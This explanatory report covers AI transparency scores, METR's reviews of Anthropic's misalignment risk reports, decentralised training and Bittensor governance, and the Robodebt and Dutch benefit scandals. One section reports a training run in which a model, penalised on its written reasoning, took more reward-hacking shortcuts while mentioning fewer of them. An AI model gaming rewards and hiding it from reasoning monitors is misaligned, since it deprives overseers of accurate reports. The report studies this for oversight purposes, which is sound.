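*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their AI models. The team writes the indicators, chooses the companies, gathers information, scores it and then discusses the results with the companies. Each indicator is a question with notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good one. A sufficient disclosure earns a point. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of people who produce data. Another 30 concern the model itself, including how the developer tested its risks, and 36 concern its use, including the developer's largest government contracts.

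For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these six, the researchers searched public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed, and a person checked what the agent found.

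In the first edition, the team sent each company its scores and let it rebut them before publication. The exchange has since become more cooperative, and companies can clarify their practices or publish new information. The index therefore creates some of the transparency it measures. In 2024, when the team first asked companies for reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This benefits the public, but a higher score may show only that the team asked a company for information.

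### The 2025 scores

The average in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, and the companies fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask difficult questions before signing a contract. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers with mid-range scores want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

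Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, and how people use their models and with what effects. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six of them, including Google and OpenAI, no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most publish plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately reports how far the test questions overlap with the training data. A model can memorise answers to questions in its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a published result reflects ability.

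A developer that releases a model's weights may disclose little else about it. The five developers with open-weight flagship models scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. A welfare agency that downloaded one of their models could run and alter it without finding out what data it was trained on.

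### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, the team replaced many of them and made the criteria for several others stricter.

The team added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI in 2025, and these four companies averaged 21.5. The other nine, which the team had also scored in 2024, averaged about 49, so adding the four lowered the 2025 average by more than 8 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

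Some of the decline is probably real. All the companies were scored on the same new indicators, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral may have lost points because it did not write its own report in 2025, but Anthropic did not write one either. Some cases also don't depend on the scoring. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but it gave no figure in 2025.

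The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced it on 9 December 2025, and Wan and colleagues published it in a journal in 2026 without a new round of scoring. The developers have since replaced the models it scored, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, so the scores are better evidence of companies' habits than of what anyone can find out about a model on sale today.

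### What a high score is worth

A company earns points for disclosing things, whatever the disclosure reveals. It gets a point for naming the outside experts who evaluated its model's risks, even if they were alarmed, and for publishing figures on how well its safeguards work, even if they work badly. This is a sensible way to reward candour, but it makes a score of 95 a poor guide to whether a model is safe. A point also doesn't establish that the disclosure is true or that anyone has read and understood it, and the experiments on notices give good reason to doubt that anyone has.

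Every indicator also counts equally. A company gets as much credit for reporting how much water it used in training as for reporting major security incidents, and the definition of the incident indicator includes no deadline for reporting them. Only a few of the 100 answers would help a claimant whose payment has stopped. The list of government contracts might show that the agency uses the model, but no indicator covers how often the agency wrongly stops payments, because the index scores developers, not deployers.

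IBM's score shows that a commercial company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same, because their training methods are presumably worth more to rivals.

### Reviewers who see more than the public

A company's disclosures are easier to trust if an outsider has checked them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One danger is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes several claims about this danger, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop several kinds of harm.

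In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

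METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR kept its conclusion, which rested mostly on the models' limited capabilities. But someone who read only the public version could have been reassured by the monitoring as well, without knowing that METR had doubts about it. Once models become capable enough, their limits will no longer be a reason for reassurance.

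This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out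 how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR separately examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this work took eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

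METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms of access allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

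Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that a conclusion in Anthropic's previous risk report lacked adequate support and expected the company to revise the public version.

Since October, METR's access has been closer to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have equipment and desks at Anthropic, which can still require some redactions. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.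 Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

Gyges wrote before the autumn reviews, and the open criticism in those reviews is some evidence that METR exercises its own judgment. The objection about authority still stands. In Bovens's terms, METR receives information and can ask questions, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity. A bank supervisor can use the state's power to penalise a bank, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor.

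### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This written reasoning is also a kind of disclosure, but training can make it unreliable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a program might pass its tests by recognising them and printing the expected answers. Over the run, the language of hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

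*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the model's reasoning, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number revealed in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would therefore have thought it was cheating slightly less, or far less if they only counted suspicious words.

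The explanation is that training makes whatever it penalises less likely. A model penalised for writing about its shortcuts can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, as the developer wants, or by mentioning fewer of them. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from one small run that was not used to train any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Even with the penalty, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained somewhat informative.

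Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic, too, exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

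This matters for any rule that relies on a model's stated reasons, including Article 86 if a deployer lets the model write the required explanations. Suppose the welfare agency buys a language model that writes a reason for each of its 300 stopped payments a day. An auditor finds that 40 of the reasons mention the claimant's foreign name, and the company retrains the model with a penalty for such reasons. A month later, none of them mention names. The agency still doesn't know whether names have stopped affecting the model's decisions or the model has only stopped mentioning them.

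It could find out by submitting 1,000 invented claims twice, once with a local name and once with a foreign one, and comparing the results. If the claims with foreign names lose their payments clearly more often, names still affect the outcome, regardless of what is written in the letters.

A regulator could also make the problem worse by fining companies for what their models' reasoning reveals, since companies would then have a motive to train models to leave it out. The regulator could instead require developers to say whether training has put pressure on the reasoning. But Google's training penalty was an accident, so an honest description of the company's intended training objectives, the disclosure covered by one of the index's indicators, would have omitted it. Developers would have to search their training runs for such accidents before they could disclose them.

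### Who should see what

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help people misuse a model, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The usual compromise is *tiered access*, in which the public, auditors and regulators see different amounts. How well this works depends on what goes in each tier, because secrecy protects different interests.

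| Information | Main cost of publishing it | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, purpose of the system, who answers for it | Embarrassment | Everyone |
| Energy and water use, pay of data workers | Embarrassment and some commercial cost | Everyone |
| Sources of training data | Lawsuits and higher licence fees | A summary for everyone, the full list for regulators and courts |
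| Training methods and allocation of computing power | Help for rivals, and possibly a faster race | Auditors and regulators, and everyone after a delay |
| Details of security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | Help for attackers | A few vetted auditors and regulators |

The third row deserves some suspicion. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one lawsuit related to training data for $1.5 billion, so developers have a strong financial reason to say little about where their data came from. Such a settlement costs the company money but may benefit the people whose work it used. In the fourth row, Anthropic's wish to avoid helping rivals is also partly in the public interest, at least for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast.

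The need for secrecy is a poor reason to refuse auditors access. If each additional reader had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document each year, six auditors would add an annual leak risk of about 0.6%, whereas publication makes disclosure certain. Company employees, many of whom may already have the same access, are probably the larger risk. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet credit-scoring case.

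The weakness of tiered access is that the public has to rely on evaluators it did not choose. Anthropic currently selects its evaluators, sets the terms of their access and can end it. A regulator could instead appoint them, or at least be required to approve their dismissal. The evaluators could keep METR's right to say when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, and a regulator could settle disputes over whether a redaction is justified. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that would help a rival today will probably be common knowledge in two years. The public could then check whether the evaluators were right to be reassured.

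## Measurements of decentralised AI networks

The public would depend less on evaluators chosen by a developer if more people could run a model themselves or help build it. Engineers have several ways of arranging this, all called decentralised AI, but each distributes something different.

| Technique | What it spreads out | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Copies of a finished model | The developer chooses the data and the training. Whoever runs a copy chooses its uses and settings. |
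| Federated learning | Training data, which stays with its holders | The organiser chooses the model, the task and the participants. Data holders choose whether to join. |
| Training over the internet | Computing | The organiser chooses the data and the test that contributions must pass. Owners of computers choose whether to join. |
| Token-governed networks | Rewards, and sometimes votes | Large token holders, and whoever can change the network's software |

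*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes *distributed* training, where one organisation coordinates computers in several places, from *decentralised* training, where a community supplies the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 across several data centres was distributed, but it gave nobody outside OpenAI a say in the model. By the paper's strict definition, no training system was fully decentralised in mid-2025. Most relied on a central server to combine the work, or on an organisation to assign and monitor it.

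### Training without pooling the data

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016. Suppose the twenty welfare agencies want a shared fraud model but are not allowed to pool their claimants' records. The fraud company sends each agency the current model. Each agency trains it on its own records and returns only the changed parameters. The company averages the parameters, usually weighting each agency by its share of the records, and sends out the result for another round.

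In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported using the method to train a brain-tumour model on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites without moving the scans. Kryś and colleagues expect similar methods to allow training on private data, such as car telemetry, that its owners would not give to an AI company.

An agency with 40% of the records has 40% of the weight in the average, but the company still picks the variables and the threshold. Federated learning therefore does more to protect privacy than to share control, and even that protection is incomplete. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send. Because the records are kept apart, auditors also can't search all of them to find out why the model rates people who move house often as less trustworthy.

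### How training over the internet works

During training, a computer reads a batch of text, measures how wrong the model's predictions were and calculates how to change each parameter. Several machines can share the work by each holding a copy of the model, reading different batches and averaging their calculated changes after every batch. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre.

Home connections are far too slow for it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second. If a machine sends and receives 32 bits for each parameter, one update takes

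2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take roughly 5,000 years.

One remedy is to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps before it compares notes with the others. Let *θ* be a parameter's shared value at the start of a round and *θ*ᵣ its value on machine *r* at the end. With *R* machines, the new shared value is

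*θ* − *α* × (1/*R*) × Σ(*θ* − *θ*ᵣ),

where *α* controls how far the shared model moves. (DiLoCo itself adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous change.) If the parameter starts at 10 and three machines finish at 9.4, 9.0 and 9.5, the average difference is 0.7. With *α* = 1, they all start the next round at 9.3.

In DiLoCo's tests, machines ran up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cut traffic by up to 500-fold. But the copies of the model drift apart as they train separately, and adding machines makes this worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

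Another remedy is to compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI did this for a language model with 72 billion parameters. For each block of 4,096 numbers, a machine sent only the 64 largest changes. Each change needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the uncompressed 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. The machine stored what it had left out and added it to the next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The machines also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than full updates at every step would have required.

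In both methods, each participant must hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Developers can instead split the model and give each machine a few of its layers. Each machine passes its results to the next, and the corrections travel back the same way. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples the computing it does, so slow connections delay training less for large models than for small ones. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

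### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

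Epoch AI thinks the technical problems can be solved but doubts that small projects can gather enough computers. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's, which Epoch AI values at $30 billion, could have trained a frontier model of late 2025. Based on these examples, Epoch AI expects that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their fast growth could last three to six years.

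The growth may end sooner than that. At 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Frontier training would have grown nearly 100-fold by then, so a gap of about 20-fold would remain when the spare computers ran out. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Such training could still produce capable models that regulators would miss if they watched only large data centres.

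Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, is the largest finished run that its developers know of. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, it took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a well-known 2024 run, but within the range Epoch AI had already reported. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* describes it as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that an engineer demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model across four connected sites in May 2026, but this was not a finished run.

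### Who controlled Covenant-72B

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could join the Covenant-72B training run without permission. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. In an average round, about 24 submitted updates and 17 of a maximum 20 had them accepted. A scoring program, the *validator*, tested whether each update improved the model and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others.

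Covenant AI chose the training text, the model's design and the scoring rules. When progress slowed late in the run, the company's team reduced *α*. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage at a single company, Cloudflare. They could decide whether to take part, but they had no vote on what they were building. Covenant AI did release the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, a benefit that OpenAI's suppliers do not get.

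### An index of concentration

Covenant AI paid participants through Bittensor, a network that rewards AI work with its own cryptocurrency token, TAO. To find out how widely power is spread in such a network, researchers often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Suppose five people hold 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the tokens. The index is

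0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415.

If each of the five holders had 20%, the sum of their squared shares would be 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, the lowest possible value for five holders. With a single holder, it is 1. In the unequal case, the largest holder also has a majority and can win any vote alone.

The index doesn't always reveal such a majority. Four holders with 25% each give an index of 0.25. One holder with 51% and 49 holders with 1% each give 0.265, almost the same figure, although the largest holder alone decides everything. It therefore helps to also count how many holders it takes to make a majority.

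### Who holds the stake in Bittensor

Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. *Miners* do the work and *validators* score it. Participants lock up tokens as *stake*, and validators with more stake have more influence over the scores. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to it. If a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0.2 and everyone else gives 0.9, the miner gets 0.2. Validators who together hold a majority of the stake can therefore hold down any miner's pay.

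In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, less than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Miners' pay correlated more strongly with their stake (mostly 0.5 to 0.8) than with validators' trust in their work (0.1 to 0.3).

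The average index for stake was 0.14, which counts as unconcentrated under traditional American competition guidelines. A low index is compatible with a few wallets holding most of the stake. Suppose 20 of a subnet's 2,000 wallets each hold 4.5% of the stake. The richest 1% then have 90%, and 12 wallets make a majority, yet the index is only about 0.04. Twelve competing firms would make a healthy market, but these wallets could set everyone's pay by agreement.

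Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may benefit if Bittensor looks bad. Their data are public, so others can check the calculations. Their wallet counts are a bigger concern. They report more than 10,000 wallets in some subnets, but a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time, according to Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. The totals presumably include many wallets that had come and gone, so a small percentage of wallets may be a large share of the participants active at one time. Miners also need little stake to do their work. Stake was still very unequal among validators alone, with the richest 1% holding a median of 66%.

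A wallet does not necessarily represent one person, since one owner can have many wallets and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers in one. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, and calculate that a majority would then require about 20% of wallets. But a rich holder could escape this cap by splitting tokens among new wallets.

Choices like these can change the conclusion. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) measured the concentration of holdings in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency token with no connection to AI. The concentration index ranged from 0.011 to 0.234, depending on decisions such as which holders to include and whether to combine addresses with the same owner.

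### After the 2025 redesign

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. The 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share until then. After the change, each subnet had its own token, and the market for these tokens determined the shares. Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network, counts 128 subnets by March 2026.

A market is open to more people than a committee of 64, but those with more money still have more influence. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that by May 2026 the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the tokens in many subnets. Only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders in a typical week. Gaspar owns a company that sells data on Bittensor and benefits from interest in the network, so his unflattering finding is somewhat more credible. His figures measure ownership of subnet tokens, not stake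 per wallet, so they can't show whether concentration has risen or fallen since Lui and Sun's study.

Concentrated control is common among token-governed organisations, including Bittensor. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) covers 54 organisations, mostly outside AI, in which token holders can delegate their votes. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten about 98%. In about two thirds of the organisations with a known quorum, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. These figures don't show that delegates collude, or that token holders object to how delegates vote.

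### Three keys

Bittensor's participants would not have controlled its rules even if stake had been evenly spread. Bittensor's *Governance* states that upgrades and other privileged changes require two of the three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, and that "there is no on-chain voting today". An apparent draft of Bittensor's developer documentation calls this a "centralized model" that helped in the early days and has to change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that Bittensor governs subnets by token-weighted voting, which is hard to reconcile with Bittensor's own account.

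Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out a replacement. A selected group of up to 20 people would submit proposals, and two of the three key-holders would have to approve each one. An approved proposal would then take effect unless a panel of up to 32 reviewers cancelled it by a 51% vote. Half the reviewers' seats would go to the largest stakeholders and half to owners of the most valuable subnets. The plan was not in operation in August 2026, and Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists upgrades up to October, has no entry for it. It would add a real check on the key-holders, but the network's wealthiest members would control that check. Small miners and users of the AI services would have no vote.

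Covenant AI had left by then. In April 2026, a month after the company published its model, its founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keys in practice. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves cut off Covenant AI's rewards, restricted its control of its chat channels and sold tokens to pressure the company.

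Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he cannot suspend rewards and has no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He admitted selling some tokens and temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves considered honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim about the keys. His denial does not settle the allegations, although Gaspar writes that he "dispelled" many of them. Bittensor's own documents confirm that three keys control the network, but they do not confirm that Steeves controls those keys.

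The dispute also shows that participants' one real power was to leave. Covenant AI sold its subnet tokens and took its expertise elsewhere, and TAO fell 15% within two hours. Other investors, who had no part in the dispute, bore much of that loss.

### Open-weight and public models

Open weights have spread much further than training over the internet. In a 2025 study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that large American companies had lost market share to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies. Many people now download versions that someone else has compressed or adapted. Longpre and colleagues warn that the popularity of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could concentrate the market again.

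Most paid use still goes to closed models. In 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the text, although open ones were far cheaper and often nearly as good. The data leave out models that people run on their own machines, so they understate the use of open models. But Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford. Someone who downloads a model's weights may therefore still depend on a cloud company.

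Anyone with the weights can test a model as often as they like without asking its developer. A claimants' union with some technical help could submit the same invented claim under two names thousands of times. If the model ran on a company's own servers, the company might notice and block the test. But the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, models with open weights but undisclosed data overtook fully open ones in downloads for the first time.

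Publicly funded developers have done better on this. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models. In August 2025, it won $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia to build more open models.

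By the same estimate, the larger Apertus model took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about thirteen times as many as Covenant-72B. A government with one supercomputer has therefore trained a model with far more computation than the largest group of strangers working over the internet. Swiss citizens did not vote on the model's design, but the institutions that built it answer to public authorities, and outsiders can examine nearly everything they did.

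Someone with a model's weights can retrain it to answer dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, so a welfare agency that adapts an open model to its own files should repeat the safety tests afterwards. Removing dangerous material from the data before training gives longer-lasting protection. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on filtered data resisted extensive retraining, though they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

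### Exit without a voice

Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists behind the index of concentration, distinguished between leaving an organisation that lets people down (*exit*) and trying to change it from within (*voice*). Technical dispersion has mostly made exit possible. A company can stop contributing its chips, an investor can sell tokens, and an agency can keep running an old copy of a model after its developer changes the terms. Open weights allow the fullest exit, because an agency with its own copy and enough computing power can change the model without permission.

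Decision-making power has spread much less. The contributors to Covenant-72B did not choose its training data, and Bittensor's participants cannot outvote the holders of three keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that even projects exploring token votes limit them to the network's technical settings and do not extend them to the models.

So far, technical dispersion has not given the people affected by an AI system a share of control over it. If the welfare agency downloaded an open fraud model, it could raise the threshold from, say, 0.7 to 0.8 without the company's permission, but its claimants would still need the agency's permission to change it.

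## Case reports of deployments without effective oversight, notice or consent

Australia and the Netherlands both ran large automated checks on benefit claimants, and official inquiries later established how they went wrong. More recent cases involve AI agents, a research experiment and a war, and most of the people affected had never used the system or consented to it. In each case, the missing condition might have prevented the harm or might only have revealed it sooner.

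### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. It used simple automation and no AI. A program compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income claimants had declared each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the claimant supplied no payslips, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

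This produces errors for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The student earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the program calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or a debt of $5,525, although the student owes nothing.

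In approving a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

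In the scheme's first year, staff applied the averaging by hand, with the same unlawful results, so the lack of a person to approve each debt does not by itself explain the failure. A caseworker would have cancelled the student's debt after obtaining the payslips, but not after checking only the arithmetic. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the department started about 20,000 a week, and obtaining payslips at the old pace would have required about fifty times as many staff.

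The scheme also lacked democratic authorisation. No statute allowed the department to base a debt on averaged income alone, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. The commission found that Cabinet approved the plan in 2015 without knowing of that advice. If ministers had asked parliament to legalise averaging, someone would probably have raised the student's case. Parliament might still have agreed, making the debts lawful but just as wrong.

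Claimants could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis. The department did not appeal. Decisions at that level were unpublished and were not binding in other cases, so the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. Publishing Carney's ruling would have cost almost nothing and might have stopped most of the debts. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a claimant, Deanna Amato. This history closely fits Cohen and Suzor's complaint about appeals that deal with one person at a time.

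The government refunded the money and paid $112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. The public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but could not punish those who had left.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare and reclaims the money if they were not entitled to it. It used a self-learning model to pick out applications for staff to examine. For several years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who examined a high-risk file received no information about why the model had flagged it.

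The model probably caused less of the harm than people often assume. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove a €200 contribution of their own could have to repay all of it. Officials could also refuse a payment plan to anyone they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. A separate fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency under suspicion, so many victims got into trouble for reasons other than a model's score.

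A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

These institutions were supposed to check one another. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court in such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, so parents who appealed lost even though their hearings were independent. Dividing power among institutions helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

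In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had epistemic access but no causal power. The scandal became public through the persistence of the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, the National Ombudsman, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws.

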